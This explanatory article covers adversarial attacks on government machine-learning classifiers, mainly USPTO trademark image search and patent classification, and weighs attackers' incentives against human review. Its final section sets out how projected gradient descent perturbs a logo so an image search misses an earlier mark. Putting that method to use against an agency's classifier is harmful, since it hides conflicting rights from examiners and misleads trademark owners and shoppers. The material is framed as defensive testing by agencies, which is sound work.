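# Adversarial manipulation of government machine-learning classifiers, with trademark and patent examination as the main case

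## What machine learning does in trademark and patent examination

Adversarial manipulation of a classifier is the deliberate alteration of an input so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while its meaning to a person stays the same. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one or more categories, such as pictures that contain a fox or inventions that concern frozen desserts. At a public agency, the input is usually a filing, such as a trademark application, a patent application or a tax return, and whoever prepares it has a stake in how the agency treats it. Computer scientists have produced adversarial inputs in the laboratory for more than a decade. How well such inputs could work against a government office depends on what the office's models do and which people also review the filing.

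*Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the 142 most significant US federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies and found that 45% had experimented with AI or machine learning. The tax and securities authorities used predictive tools to pick enforcement targets, and food safety inspectors used predictions to help choose which sites to test. The survey also includes the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which grants patents and registers trademarks, as an agency that uses these tools in adjudication, meaning decisions on individual claims to a right or benefit.

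Trademark examination is a convenient main case because the inputs are small (a picture, a few words, a list of goods), anyone can read the files, and the office receives enough filings to have strong reasons to automate. *Remarks by Director Squires* (Squires, 2026) reports more than 824,000 trademark filings for fiscal year 2025.

### A logo's route through the office

Suppose a coffee roaster wants to register a logo that shows a fox curled up inside a cup, above the words KWIK FOX. The roaster must apply online through Trademark Center, according to the USPTO's *Trademark Center updates and training*. The application includes the drawing and a written description of it, and lists the goods the mark will appear on, here roasted coffee beans.

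Before one of its lawyers examines the application, the office adds up to three kinds of label to make it searchable. An international class is a numbered category of goods or services, such as class 30, which includes coffee. A design search code is a six-digit number for a picture element. Every mark with a picture element gets at least one code, according to the USPTO's *Online trademark tools*, and the fox and the cup would each get their own. A pseudo mark is the ordinary spelling of an unusually spelled mark. If KWIK FOX has the pseudo mark QUICK FOX, a search for the ordinary spelling also finds it. Until 2026 employees added these labels by hand, and the work had fallen about five months behind.

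An examining attorney then searches for earlier marks that might block the application. GleanMark, a trademark search vendor, says this search runs mainly on text (the words of the mark, pseudo marks and design codes). The attorney uses the results to decide whether there is a likelihood of confusion, which is the test for refusing a mark too close to an earlier one, given the goods or services of both. Piracy Monitor's *US Patent & Trademark Office visual image search and AI trademark classification* (2026) relays the USPTO's reasoning that if the marks are similar and the goods related, consumers are likely to believe that both come from the same source. So a rather different fox on packets of tea might block the roaster's application, even though an almost identical fox on tractor tyres might not.

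A separate legal question is whether a mark is distinctive, meaning that it can identify one seller at all. The word COFFEE cannot do that for coffee, and neither can the misspelling KOFFEE. The answer does not depend on earlier marks, so even a perfect search for similar logos would not help with this half of the attorney's work.

If the attorney finds a ground for refusal, the roaster receives a letter and can argue or amend. Otherwise the office publishes the mark in the weekly Trademark Official Gazette, and others have 30 days to oppose it. Private attorneys and professional search firms regularly read the Gazette for their clients, so they have a commercial motive to notice a mark that the examiner should have refused. The wait for the examiner's first action was 4.45 months in the first half of fiscal 2026, down from 5.6, according to the USPTO's *Reducing trademark pendency, improving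 processing*.

### How a model compares two logos

Design codes are crude. Thousands of logos can share the code for a cup, and two people may code the same shape differently. An image similarity search instead uses a neural network to convert each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar pictures have embeddings that are close together. The system stores an embedding for every mark in the database and measures how close each one is to the embedding of the query picture.

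A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products; the bottom line divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the roaster's fox-in-a-cup be (2, 1, 2), and let the register hold three earlier marks:

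| Earlier mark | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| A fox wrapped around a mug | (2, 2, 1) | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| A wolf's head on a badge | (0, 3, 4) | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| A single coffee bean | (2, −2, 1) | 4/9 = 0.44 |

Ranking means sorting the list by that last column, with the highest scores first. The scores have no legal meaning. A score of 0.89 does not mean that confusion is 89% likely, and it does not reflect what the two businesses sell.

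Judging such a search requires knowing which marks it should have found. Suppose the full register holds five earlier marks that a careful examiner would want to see before deciding on the fox, and the search returns twenty results, including four of those five. Recall, the share of relevant items that a search returns, is 4/5, or 80%. Precision, the share of returned items that are relevant, is 4/20, or 20%. The low precision is a nuisance for the examiner, who spends a few extra minutes scrolling. But if the missing mark is the one that should block registration, the search leads to the same wrong result as one that found nothing.

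When an examiner searches with the picture on file, the model turns the applicant's own drawing into numbers, so the applicant supplies the query. Ordinary search engines rarely let someone who would benefit from a bad result control the search terms.

### Where a model's error reaches the examiner

When a model assigns the wrong category to a mark, the error stays in the database and affects later searches. Say a coding model mistakes the curled fox for a cat. An examiner who looks at the drawing will probably still search for foxes, and the earlier marks keep the codes they received years ago. But the roaster's own mark is now listed under cats, so the next examiner who searches the fox code for someone else's application will not find it. A missing pseudo mark causes the same problem in word searches. The wrong code therefore does more to hide the roaster's mark from later searches than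 to help the roaster through examination, unless the examiner starts the search from the assigned codes.

With a ranking model, the harm is immediate and leaves little trace. The earlier fox-and-mug mark is still in the database with the right codes, but it has dropped from first place to four-hundredth, and the examiner stopped reading at the fiftieth result. The list looks normal because a ranked list always has something at the top. Unlike a wrong code, which an examiner can correct on sight, a missing logo goes unnoticed by an examiner who has never seen it. Examiners therefore need another way to find the mark, such as a code search, a word search or memory.

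If a model made the decisions itself, no person could catch its errors before they affected the applicant. The USPTO has announced no such model for trademarks. *Head of the class*, an undated USPTO notice from after 1 July 2026, describes the approach to the examining attorneys' own software as "Examining attorneys lead, tools support." How firmly people lead when a tool has already proposed an answer is a question about human review. Predictive tools at enforcement agencies come closer to making decisions than they may appear to, because a business scored as low-risk may never be inspected, whereas every trademark application at least reaches a person.

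### From the 2020 prototypes to Class ACT

The USPTO tested machine coding and ranking of logos well before it put either into general use. One prototype reported in 2020 suggested design search codes for logos. It used a convolutional neural network, a type of model that detects small visual patterns and combines them into larger shapes. A second prototype took a logo and returned a ranked list of similar marks. By GleanMark's account, the office had the image search in beta testing early that year and shelved it when the pandemic began. Other projects then took priority, including replacing a 42-year-old record-keeping system and moving to the cloud. In April 2025, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described trademark image search for examiners as something the office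 was still working toward.

On 19 March 2026 the USPTO (2026) announced the Trademark Classification Agentic Codification Tool, or Class ACT, one of several tools that arrived within weeks of each other. It assigns international classes to applications that lack them, and adds design search codes and pseudo marks. The office promised that it would cut preparation from five months to five minutes. The tool had processed more than 67,000 filings by late April, according to *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), the law firm Snell & Wilmer's account of a USPTO webinar. The office later put the total at 250,000.

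The USPTO (2026) wrote in its announcement that people at the office still review these codes, but it has said little about how. It also wrote that the benefits reach examining attorneys and the public "almost instantly". Both can be true only if the codes go live before anyone checks them, or if the check is very quick. The office claims "a high level of accuracy" without giving a figure, and it doesn't report what share of codes reviewers change or how long a correction takes. Those numbers matter to an agency worried about manipulation, because a wrong code does damage for as long as it stays in the searchable record. Mixon (2026), in *Innovation at the USPTO! New Agentic AI and Image Search AI Features*, points out that examiners rely on these codes when they search.

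Since February 2026, the USPTO has also used design codes to index sound and motion marks, according to slides it presented on 25 March (USPTO, 2026).

A fourth function of Class ACT serves applicants. For a logo, Trademark Center can propose a mark description ("a fox curled inside a cup") and a colour claim, which lists the colours that form part of the mark. The applicant can edit or delete the proposal. The office planned this function because it sends many letters requiring applicants to amend their descriptions, and it had set the launch for 23 April 2026. An error in the proposal becomes part of the filing only if the applicant accepts it, and the examiner can still compare it with the drawing.

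Image search returned as a public service in beta on 2 April 2026, according to the USPTO's *Trademarks introduces AI features to make your experience easier* (2026). Anyone with a USPTO.gov account can upload a picture and receive similar marks from the database. Piracy Monitor reported that the feature had since moved to full production, but the USPTO's *Trademark search system updates* page still listed it as beta in late October. The same page advises people to search by design code as well, since the two methods may deliver different results. This advice also makes sense for examiners, because a logo that defeats an image model may still carry the right design codes.

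Clarivate (2026), an information company and USPTO contractor, says that it supplies the image search and that related versions are available in products it sells to law firms and corporate trademark teams. The law firm Akerman notes that the USPTO has published no detailed specification of the matching algorithm.

It is not publicly known whether examining attorneys use the same image model as the public. The available statements suggest that the tool is meant for outsiders. The March slides call the new word and image search an improvement to "external search", the USPTO's later notice says that it "allows customers to upload an image", and Clarivate lists the users as applicants, practitioners and registrants. None of these sources mentions examining attorneys or rules out their using the tool, and an attorney could presumably open the public website like anyone else. An outside test can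 therefore show only how the public search behaves. If somebody altered a logo so that the public search no longer found the most similar earlier mark, this would matter for registration only if examiners used the same model, or one that made the same mistakes, and had no other way to find that mark.

Since 1 July 2026 all trademark staff, including examining attorneys, have had access to Scout LLM, a general-purpose assistant that the USPTO runs on its own platform. It is a large language model (a system that generates text in answer to written instructions), and staff can use it to summarise information, research topics, analyse data and draft text. The March slides also list a "filing behavior anomaly tool" in development and a "risk predictor" for which the office was seeking information from vendors. Such tools would help the office choose whom to investigate, much as enforcement models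 do at other agencies.

### Patent applications: the code chooses the reader

Categories matter more in patent examination than in trademark examination. The Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which the USPTO runs with the European Patent Office, sorts inventions into a tree of increasingly narrow subjects. The Office of Inspector General gives the example of an ice cream maker with a rotating container that holds a cooling medium. Section A covers human necessities, A23 the treatment of foods, A23G the preparation of ice cream among other things, and A23G 9/086 this particular kind of machine. One application can have dozens of these codes.

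At least one code must also carry a mark called C* ("C-star"), which shows that the code describes something the applicant claims as the invention, rather than something the document only mentions. The USPTO uses the C* codes to route the application to an examiner and to set how much time that examiner gets. The codes also organise the search for prior art, the earlier patents, articles and other public material that could show the invention is not new. A wrong C* can therefore send the ice cream machine to an examiner who specialises in refrigeration plant, gets a different amount of time and searches in different places. An applicant who expected one unit to be more lenient than another would have a reason to influence which codes are marked C*.

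The USPTO has been slow to automate the assignment of these codes. It built a tool in-house to assign CPC codes and C* marks, but the tool had performance and maintenance problems, and only the C* part was put into use. In October 2022 the USPTO hired a contractor to build a better version, which was still unreleased in August 2024. Slides from June 2025 by the USPTO (2025) list automatic CPC classification among current tools but do not show how much of the work it does. Routing also had problems unrelated to AI. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the USPTO "did not effectively design and implement CPC-based routing" at a time when it relied on contractors for the initial classification.

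As a human check, each primary examiner must personally review the original classification and can file a challenge to have a C* mark added or removed. But in the Inspector General's survey for the 2025 audit, only 56% of respondents knew that AI was applying C* marks. (1,822 of 8,805 examiners completed the survey, too few to generalize to the rest.) The office had planned to judge the tool by how often examiners challenged its output, but its business case said that "less than X% of the documents" should need a challenge, and nobody ever replaced the X with a number. An agency that hasn't established its normal error rate will struggle to notice when someone is pushing the errors in one direction.

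Patent examiners have two text tools that rank documents for the prior art search. More Like This Document, released in October 2021, starts from a document the examiner has already found and returns others like it. Similarity Search, released in September 2022, starts from a passage of the application, such as the abstract, and returns similar patent documents. Applicants have more direct influence on Similarity Search because they write the text it uses as a query, while the starting document in More Like This Document is usually someone else's. Of the survey respondents who had used the tools, 40% were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36% with Similarity Search. The Inspector General also found that the USPTO, after spending about $71.5 million on the patent search tool, tracked how many examiners used it but not whether their searches improved.

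Generative AI has a smaller role in patent examination than in trademark examination. As of the April 2026 webinar that Snell & Wilmer reported on, patent examiners could not use it for official examination, though supervisors had a version to try out and the office planned narrow pilot projects.

USPTO examiners are known to search by image when examining design patents, which protect an object's appearance. The USPTO notice *Design Vision* (2025) introduced an image-search tool of that name to design examiners in July 2025. An examiner can combine up to seven images in one query, give some visual features more weight than others, focus on one part of a picture, and filter by text or class. These controls let the examiner change the ranking of results, which would hinder someone who had tuned a drawing against a single fixed ranking.

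Design Vision searches patents, trademarks and industrial designs from more than 80 registers, including those of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). Both have offered the public an image search for years, WIPO in its Global Brand Database and the EUIPO in its eSearch plus service. When a US examiner uses Design Vision, the application file records which of the applicant's images the examiner searched with, the filters used and the results. The search printout omits the uploaded images to keep unpublished applications confidential.

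## Who might manipulate an agency's classifier, and what they would gain

Applicants supply the drawing, the words and the list of goods that a trademark office's models process, so almost any applicant could try to mislead a model, but few have a reason to. An agency identifies those who do in a threat assessment, which records each possible attacker's goal, knowledge of the model and access to it, as well as the resources an attempt would take and what success would be worth.

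### A worked entry

Suppose the coffee roaster has already printed its packaging when its lawyer finds the earlier mark, the fox wrapped around a mug. The roaster would want to keep that mark out of the results the examiner reads. It would know little about how the USPTO's image matching works, because the office has published no detailed specification. But it could upload any picture to the public image search and see which marks rank as similar, though the office has not said whether examiners use the same model. The attempt would take a specialist's time, and the roaster would gain the registration, minus what it could have had by redrawing the fox.

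A business that finds a conflict before launch can usually replace its logo for the cost of a few hours of design work, so deceiving the office is worth only the difference in value between the logo it wants and the next best one.

Some invented numbers show which parts of the entry matter most. The roaster would pay $30,000 to keep this exact logo. There is a 60% chance that an altered drawing pushes the earlier mark below the results the examiner reads, a 20% chance that the examiner then misses it in the code and word searches as well, and a 50% chance that its owner fails to oppose the application after publication. All three things have to happen:

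0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06

A 6% chance of $30,000 is worth $1,800, so if the specialist charges $5,000, a sensible roaster redraws the fox. But if examiners come to trust the image search and rarely run the others, the 20% becomes 90%. The chance of success rises to 27%, and the attempt is worth $8,100, which is more than the specialist's fee. The change in examiners' habits makes the attempt worthwhile, even though the model is no easier to fool.

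The cost can also fall. Most of the $5,000 goes on working out how to alter a logo, and if the method works on other logos, a filing service can pay for it once and spread the expense over a thousand clients. At $5 per client, even the 6% chance is well worth the money. An agency should therefore worry more about bulk filers than about a lone roaster.

### Kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) updated in March 2025. The vocabulary covers the stage of a model's life at which an attack happens and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026). An agency has to add the attacker's costs and gains itself, since those depend on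 what the agency grants.

NIST uses "evasion" to mean altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, as the roaster would do with a doctored drawing. It uses "data poisoning" to mean tampering with the examples a model learns from so that it makes mistakes later, perhaps on inputs the attacker never touches. Computer scientists also study model extraction, in which someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. Extraction alone doesn't win anyone a trademark, but someone with a good copy can privately test evasions on it as often as they like.

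How hard it is to evade a classifier depends heavily on the attacker's access to it. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals and can calculate which changes to an input will mislead it. One with black-box access, such as a user of the public image search, sees only the outputs and has to find those changes by trial and error.

Five goals cover most of what an outsider might want from an agency's model:

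| Goal | Kind of attack | What the attacker controls | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an earlier trademark | Evasion | The drawing and words of the new mark | The examiner, through another search; the earlier mark's owner |
| Steer a patent application to a lenient unit | Evasion | The text and drawings | The examiner who receives it |
| Avoid an inspection | Evasion | The business's own disclosures | Possibly nobody |
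| Make a rival's filing look suspect | Evasion or poisoning | Other filings, but not the rival's | The rival |
| Corrupt future training data | Poisoning | Filings and corrections that the agency may learn from | Staff who check the training data |

### Hiding an earlier trademark

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, describe a hypothetical scenario for the first of these goals. They start from a prototype image search that returned four similar logos for the World Wildlife Fund's panda. They argue that a firm aware that an office used such a search could train its own model to alter a logo so that the search fails to retrieve earlier marks a person would see as similar. They write that a firm "could, in theory" do this, and they name none that has.

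In a footnote, Engstrom and Ho wrongly describe the aim as fooling examiners into thinking that the mark is distinctive. The USPTO's image search looks for similar earlier marks, so a search that returns no close match suggests only that no earlier mark stands in the way. An examiner would refuse KOFFEE for coffee as not distinctive even if nobody had filed it before. To deceive an office about distinctiveness, an attacker would need to fool a model that assesses it. Such models may exist elsewhere. Katyal and Kesari (2020), in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector*, report that Singapore's office uses machine learning to help measure distinctiveness.

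The version in the article's main text, where the search misses a similar earlier mark, makes legal sense, but it depends on Engstrom and Ho's assumption that image search would replace examiners' manual searches by design code. That has not happened at the USPTO, which still assigns design codes to every logo and advises the public to search by both image and code. In the roaster's calculation, this assumption accounts for the difference between 20% and 90%.

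They also note that the owner of the earlier mark can still go to court under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. A trademark is also hard to hide, because the roaster has to put the fox logo on shop shelves, where the owner of the other fox logo may see it.

In the meantime, the roaster would have gained the benefits of registration that Beebe and Fromer (2020) list in *Fake Trademark Specimens*: a legal presumption that the mark is valid and belongs to the registrant, nationwide priority from the date of application, and access to statutory damages (sums fixed by law) against counterfeiters. The presumption shifts the burden in a dispute but does not settle it.

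Engstrom and Ho worry that rich firms would benefit most, because they can afford to hire computer scientists. Beebe and Fromer found, however, that between 2003 and 2017 the office issued a refusal for likelihood of confusion to 14.9% of applications from people and firms that had filed only once, against 12.8% of the rest. They use single filers as a rough stand-in for small businesses. So applicants who lack the means to manipulate a classifier are slightly more likely to face a refusal that would give them a motive to do it. This again makes a service that sold them the means the likelier danger.

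### Steering a patent application

In *Government by Algorithm*, Engstrom and colleagues suggest a similar scenario for patents, in which applicants could add noise to the images in an application so that a model misclassifies it and sends it to a unit that grants more patents. This too is hypothetical, and the same report gives a reason to doubt that it would be the easiest way to reach such a unit. The contractor's classifier that the USPTO then relied on used the description of the invention, the claims (the numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover) and the drawings, and human experts worked alongside it. A doctored drawing would have had to outweigh the text and get past the experts. Patent drawings are also mostly black lines on white, which makes stray specks easy to see.

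Changing the wording of an application is easier. The maker of the ice cream machine can truthfully describe it mainly as a way of preparing food or mainly as a cooling apparatus. Engstrom and colleagues say that applicants "have long tweaked their applications" to reach units with higher grant rates, and they expect automatic classification to encourage more of it. They give no figures for how many applicants do this or how often it works, so an agency's assessment should treat it as a plausible practice of unknown extent.

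Deliberate steering would be hard to measure, because applications often land in the wrong unit by mistake. In a 2016 survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, 75% of patent examiners said they had come across misclassified applications. The direction of the errors is more informative than their number. If specialists reclassified a random sample without knowing where each application had gone, honest mistakes should turn out to have sent applications to lenient and strict units roughly in proportion to the units' size. A surplus of mistakes that favour the applicant would be a sign of steering.

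Engstrom and colleagues raise another risk, which belongs under "knowledge" in the assessment. The company that provided the classification tool also sold services to patent applicants and advertised its USPTO experience when selling them. Engstrom and colleagues do not report that the company leaked anything, but an attacker who can hire people familiar with a model does not need to extract it. About a third of the AI uses they found across the federal government came from commercial suppliers.

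### Inspections, rivals and training data

A business that wants to avoid inspection usually has far fewer chances to test an agency's model than a trademark applicant does. The applicant can upload many pictures to the public image search and get a new answer each time, while a food plant learns only whether an inspector came that year, which may have had nothing to do with the model. A company with several hundred plants gets several hundred answers a year and can compare them, which is one reason to expect large, well-staffed businesses to be better at manipulating these models. Engstrom and Ho make this point about investment banks, whose quantitative staff might work out how the securities regulator's risk model evaluates their disclosures.

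This attack is harder to prepare but also harder to catch. No competitor stands to lose a trademark and no examiner opens the file, so Engstrom and Ho warn that the regulator might never detect it. The gain can also recur with every round of inspections. Tax authorities already face a low-technology form of the problem. When they begin to pursue one kind of illegal shelter, taxpayers and their advisers devise new ones, and a model trained on the old kind recognises the new ones only if they are similar enough.

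Making a rival look suspect is also difficult, because the attacker cannot edit the rival's filing. Engstrom and colleagues describe a similar danger at the border, where someone with technical details of the government's face recognition might trick it into matching an innocent person's face with the no-fly list. For a trademark office, suppose that the anomaly tool the USPTO is developing flagged batches of applications with the same pictures or wording. The office has not published how the tool will work. A competitor could then file a dozen junk applications that copy the roaster's, so that the genuine one looked like part of the batch. The competitor would gain a delay of some months, which might matter if it were launching a rival coffee before Christmas. It would have to pay a dozen filing fees, and the applications could be traced to the account that paid them.

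Poisoning a classifier's training data takes the most patience. Engstrom and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the targets of regulation gain access to the tool and feed it bad data. An outsider would more likely introduce errors through the agency's ordinary records. At the USPTO, applicants and the public can suggest changes to the design codes on a mark. If the office used the amended codes to train its next coding model, someone could suggest wrong ones. They would need to get a great many past the staff and then wait for a new model, and few applicants plan that far ahead. The model's errors would also help every other applicant as much as themselves. Poisoning would be harder still for patents, because the contractor's model learned from labels that human experts assigned, and the attacker would have to mislead those experts first.

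### Commercial search tools as substitute models

An attacker who cannot inspect an office's model can practise on a substitute model, which the attacker builds or buys for this purpose. The attack transfers if an altered input made on the substitute also succeeds against the office's model. Applicants can already buy software that predicts how the office will react to a name, and Katyal and Kesari measured how well some of it worked.

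They collected names that the USPTO had recently refused for likelihood of confusion. In 2019 and 2020 they ran 115 of them through TESS, the office's free public search tool at the time, and four private tools. They counted how many of the earlier marks named in the refusals each tool returned.

| Search tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| TrademarkNow | 0.69 | 0.063 |
| Markify | 0.61 | 0.007 |
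| Corsearch | 0.37 | 0.028 |
| TESS (USPTO) | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Trademarkia | 0.11 | 0.049 |

The 0.15 describes a basic search of the kind an applicant might run, without the variations a trained examiner would try. It does not mean that examiners miss 85% of conflicts, because every one of these earlier marks came from a refusal, so someone at the office had found it. The gap also narrows a good deal when Katyal and Kesari measure only whether a tool found at least one of the blocking marks. On that measure, TESS did about as well as most of its competitors. They write that every private tool had higher recall than TESS, but their figures put Trademarkia below it. Markify paid for the research, though they state that they had complete freedom in carrying it out. They also could not tell whether the private tools had already learned from the same refusals, which would inflate those tools'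 results.

Even so, by 2020 an applicant with some money could predict the office's objections far better than one who relied on the free search. Markify says it built its algorithm on a statistical analysis of more than 8,000 cases in which an official had ruled two marks confusingly similar. Katyal and Kesari describe such tools in general as attempts to model how trademark office staff make decisions.

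A commercial tool could therefore serve as a substitute for an office's own model. If the office trained its model on its past rulings, the two models would have learned from much the same examples and would probably share some mistakes. A user of the commercial tool can try one variant of a name after another and check the risk scores without an examiner seeing the attempts. A variant that scores low only because of a quirk in the tool then has a better than random chance of getting past the office's model too. This is an inference from how the tools work; Katyal and Kesari do not discuss using them this way.

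The inference is limited because a tool trained to predict refusals approximates the examiner's judgement, whereas the office's search model ranks marks by similarity. An attacker may therefore learn little about the search model from the tool's errors. The tools in the comparison also worked only on names, so they would not help with logos. For those, Clarivate sells law firms related versions of the USPTO's image search, which are closer substitutes for the office's model. An agency can test how often logos altered to evade one image model also evade another.

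### Honest adaptation and gaming

Most people who use tools that score a trademark's risk do what the office would like. If a name gets a high risk score, they choose another. Katyal and Kesari expect this to change the system over time. In their theoretical model, private firms build tools from the office's past decisions, and the tools' advice changes which marks people apply for. The office adjusts its algorithms and procedures in response, the firms retrain on the new decisions, and the cycle repeats. Katyal and Kesari call this an adversarial machine-learning problem, but they use the phrase for any setting where the data shift in response to outside pressure. They mostly welcome the result and write that, ideally, the easy cases gradually disappear.

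There may be early signs of such a shift. Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase* reports that the share of US applications filed before the applicant has used the mark rose over two years. Attorneys link the rise to AI tools and to lawyers who file many applications at once to see which succeed. Because the law allows such filings and the explanation is the attorneys' impression, it would be wrong to count them as attacks.

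An agency therefore needs to distinguish adaptation from gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, trace gaming to the use of proxies, which are measurable signs that a decision-maker uses to estimate something harder to observe. A visual similarity score, for example, is a proxy for whether shoppers would confuse two brands. Engstrom and colleagues describe parties who obtain a favourable result without changing the characteristic that the algorithm is meant to measure. On these accounts, gaming means changing the proxy without changing the underlying facts.

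A roaster who swaps the fox for a heron has changed the facts, because shoppers will no longer confuse the two coffees, whereas adding a faint pattern that only a model detects changes nothing for shoppers. Some cases fall awkwardly in between. For example, the roaster might accurately describe the fox in its application as "a stylised animal", but it may have chosen the phrase to avoid the code for foxes. The examiner can still see the drawing, so would probably just ask for a better description.

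Bambauer and Zarsky divide the tactics into avoidance, alteration and obfuscation. The vague description is a mild case of avoidance, the faint pattern is alteration, and a flood of junk applications meant to bury a real one would be obfuscation. Bambauer and Zarsky do not consider all gaming wrong. It gives people some control over how others judge them, which they count as a gain in autonomy and weigh against losses in accuracy, fairness between groups and efficiency. Engstrom and colleagues mention the suggestion that lax tax enforcement in the cash economy has desirable effects because it leaves more money with poor people.

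That defence is much weaker for trademarks and patents. A claimant who learns which words help a benefits application may well deserve the benefit, and all taxpayers share the cost. But when the roaster hides an earlier fox trademark, it harms that trademark's owner and shoppers who buy the wrong coffee. An examining office can treat gaming as harmful in its threat assessment without settling whether it always is.

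### What applicants have done

Applicants have deceived the USPTO with altered pictures. An applicant who claims to be using a mark already must submit a specimen, usually a photograph of the mark on the goods. Beebe and Fromer drew a random sample of 365 from the 6,752 such applications that came from China in 2017 and covered only clothing. They looked for signs of fakery, such as breaks in the image where someone had edited it, the same photograph under another company's brand, or a tag stuck on top of another tag.

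Beebe and Fromer estimated that 66.9% of the applications contained fraudulent specimens. The office had refused only 13.4% of the sample on that ground. Of the 244 applications they flagged, 59.8% were published and 38.9% were registered.

The 66.9% estimate depends partly on what counts as a sign of fraud. Beebe and Fromer included marks that were unpronounceable nonsense words, while acknowledging that some online sellers really do use such names. Without that sign, the estimate falls to 39.7%, still about three times the office's refusal rate. The most direct evidence, visible breaks that pointed to digital editing, appeared in 26% of the sample. Beebe and Fromer also calculated that if clothing were typical, about 28,585 applications from China that year would have been fraudulent, or 14% of all US applications based on existing use, but the study cannot show whether clothing is typical.

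The likely motive was a modest profit. Beebe and Fromer cite evidence that some regional governments in China paid people about $800 for each US registration, while filing cost less than $300. A profit of about $500 apparently attracted a great many applicants, though it depended on doing very little work per filing. For a threat assessment, this suggests that an attacker is more likely to be a bulk filer with an inexpensive method that works often enough than a wealthy firm with a research team.

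These images got past people, and they are not evidence that anyone has attacked a model. Misleading a classifier with a picture that looks normal takes different skills from pasting a brand name onto a photograph of a shirt. The fakes could still cause trouble for a model later. About 95 of the flagged applications in the sample ended in registration. If an office trained a fraud detector on its past decisions and treated every registered mark as genuine, the detector would learn to accept such fakes, even if nobody had planned to poison its training data.

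Engstrom and colleagues, Engstrom and Ho, and Katyal and Kesari discuss an attack on an office's own model only as a possibility, and none describes a real filing that misled such a model. All three works date from 2020, when the USPTO's image models were still prototypes and there was little to attack.

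## Testing an image similarity search against altered logos

An agency can test its image search before a real attack occurs. It can take logos whose closest earlier marks it already knows, alter them in ways a person would overlook, and count how many of those earlier marks drop out of the results. Computer scientists have run many such experiments on photograph searches and a few on logo searches, and their results suggest which alterations an agency should try first.

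### Why tiny changes add up

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Most files allow 256 shades, so the smallest change to a pixel is 1/255. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel. At ε = 4/255, a white pixel can turn only a very faint grey, which few people would notice.

Changes this small can still have a large effect because a model combines evidence from every pixel. The simplest kind of model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score for "fox". Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score upwards, by a total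 of

(4/255) × 10,000 × 0.01 ≈ 1.57

If a typical fox scores 1 point more than a typical cat, this change is enough to make the model mistake a cat for a fox. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the upward and downward pushes mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size and a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, the score typically moves by (4/255) × 0.01 × √10,000, or about 0.016, a hundred times less. A search that handles grainy scans well may therefore still fail on noise computed to fool it.

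### How an attack moves an embedding

A neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum when the picture changes only slightly, although it is much more complicated overall. The weights are then the values in the gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each pixel changed a little.

In an image search, the output that matters is the embedding. Let f(x) be the embedding of a picture x, and let δ be the list of changes to its pixels. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*, define the attacker's task as choosing δ to

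maximise the distance between f(x + δ) and f(x), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

while every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. If the model scales all embeddings to length 1, the square of this distance is 2 − 2 cos(f(x + δ), f(x)), so a greater distance always means a lower cosine similarity.

The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent. It starts with a small random δ, because at δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. In each round it computes the gradient, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the distance, and trims any change that exceeds ε or takes a pixel outside the range from 0 to 1. The gradient changes after each step, so the attacker repeats the round, often 100 times.

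Suppose the coffee roaster's fox has a more realistic embedding, with several hundred numbers instead of three, and lies 20 degrees from the earlier fox-and-mug mark. Their cosine similarity is 0.94, which puts the earlier mark near the top of the search results. The attack increases the angle to 45 degrees and lowers the similarity to 0.71. If the last result the examiner reads has a similarity of 0.80, the examiner doesn't see the earlier mark.

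This form of the attack moves the fox's embedding away from its own original position, not specifically away from the earlier mark. With hundreds of dimensions, most directions are almost perpendicular to the direction of any given mark, so the embedding might have to turn about 41 degrees to end up 45 degrees from the earlier mark, compared with 25 degrees if it turned directly away. Because the register is public, a trademark applicant can find the earlier mark and move the embedding directly away from it.

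The cut-off of 0.80 is not fixed either, because examiners read a certain number of results regardless of how similar they are. If few other marks have embeddings near the altered fox, the fiftieth result might have a similarity of only 0.65, and the earlier mark would still be on the list at 0.71. A test should therefore measure how far the earlier mark drops in the ranking, since angles alone could exaggerate the harm.

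### Queries, stored marks and targets

During examination, the applicant's drawing is the query. Once the drawing is in the database, it is also an item that other people's searches can return. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so if both searches use the same model and the altered fox is 45 degrees from the fox-and-mug mark, the owner of that mark will also have trouble finding the fox by searching with the mark.

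Most experiments alter the query image. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, left targeted attacks on stored images as an open problem. An agency should test stored images too, because the effect of an altered one lasts until the agency replaces its model and computes new embeddings.

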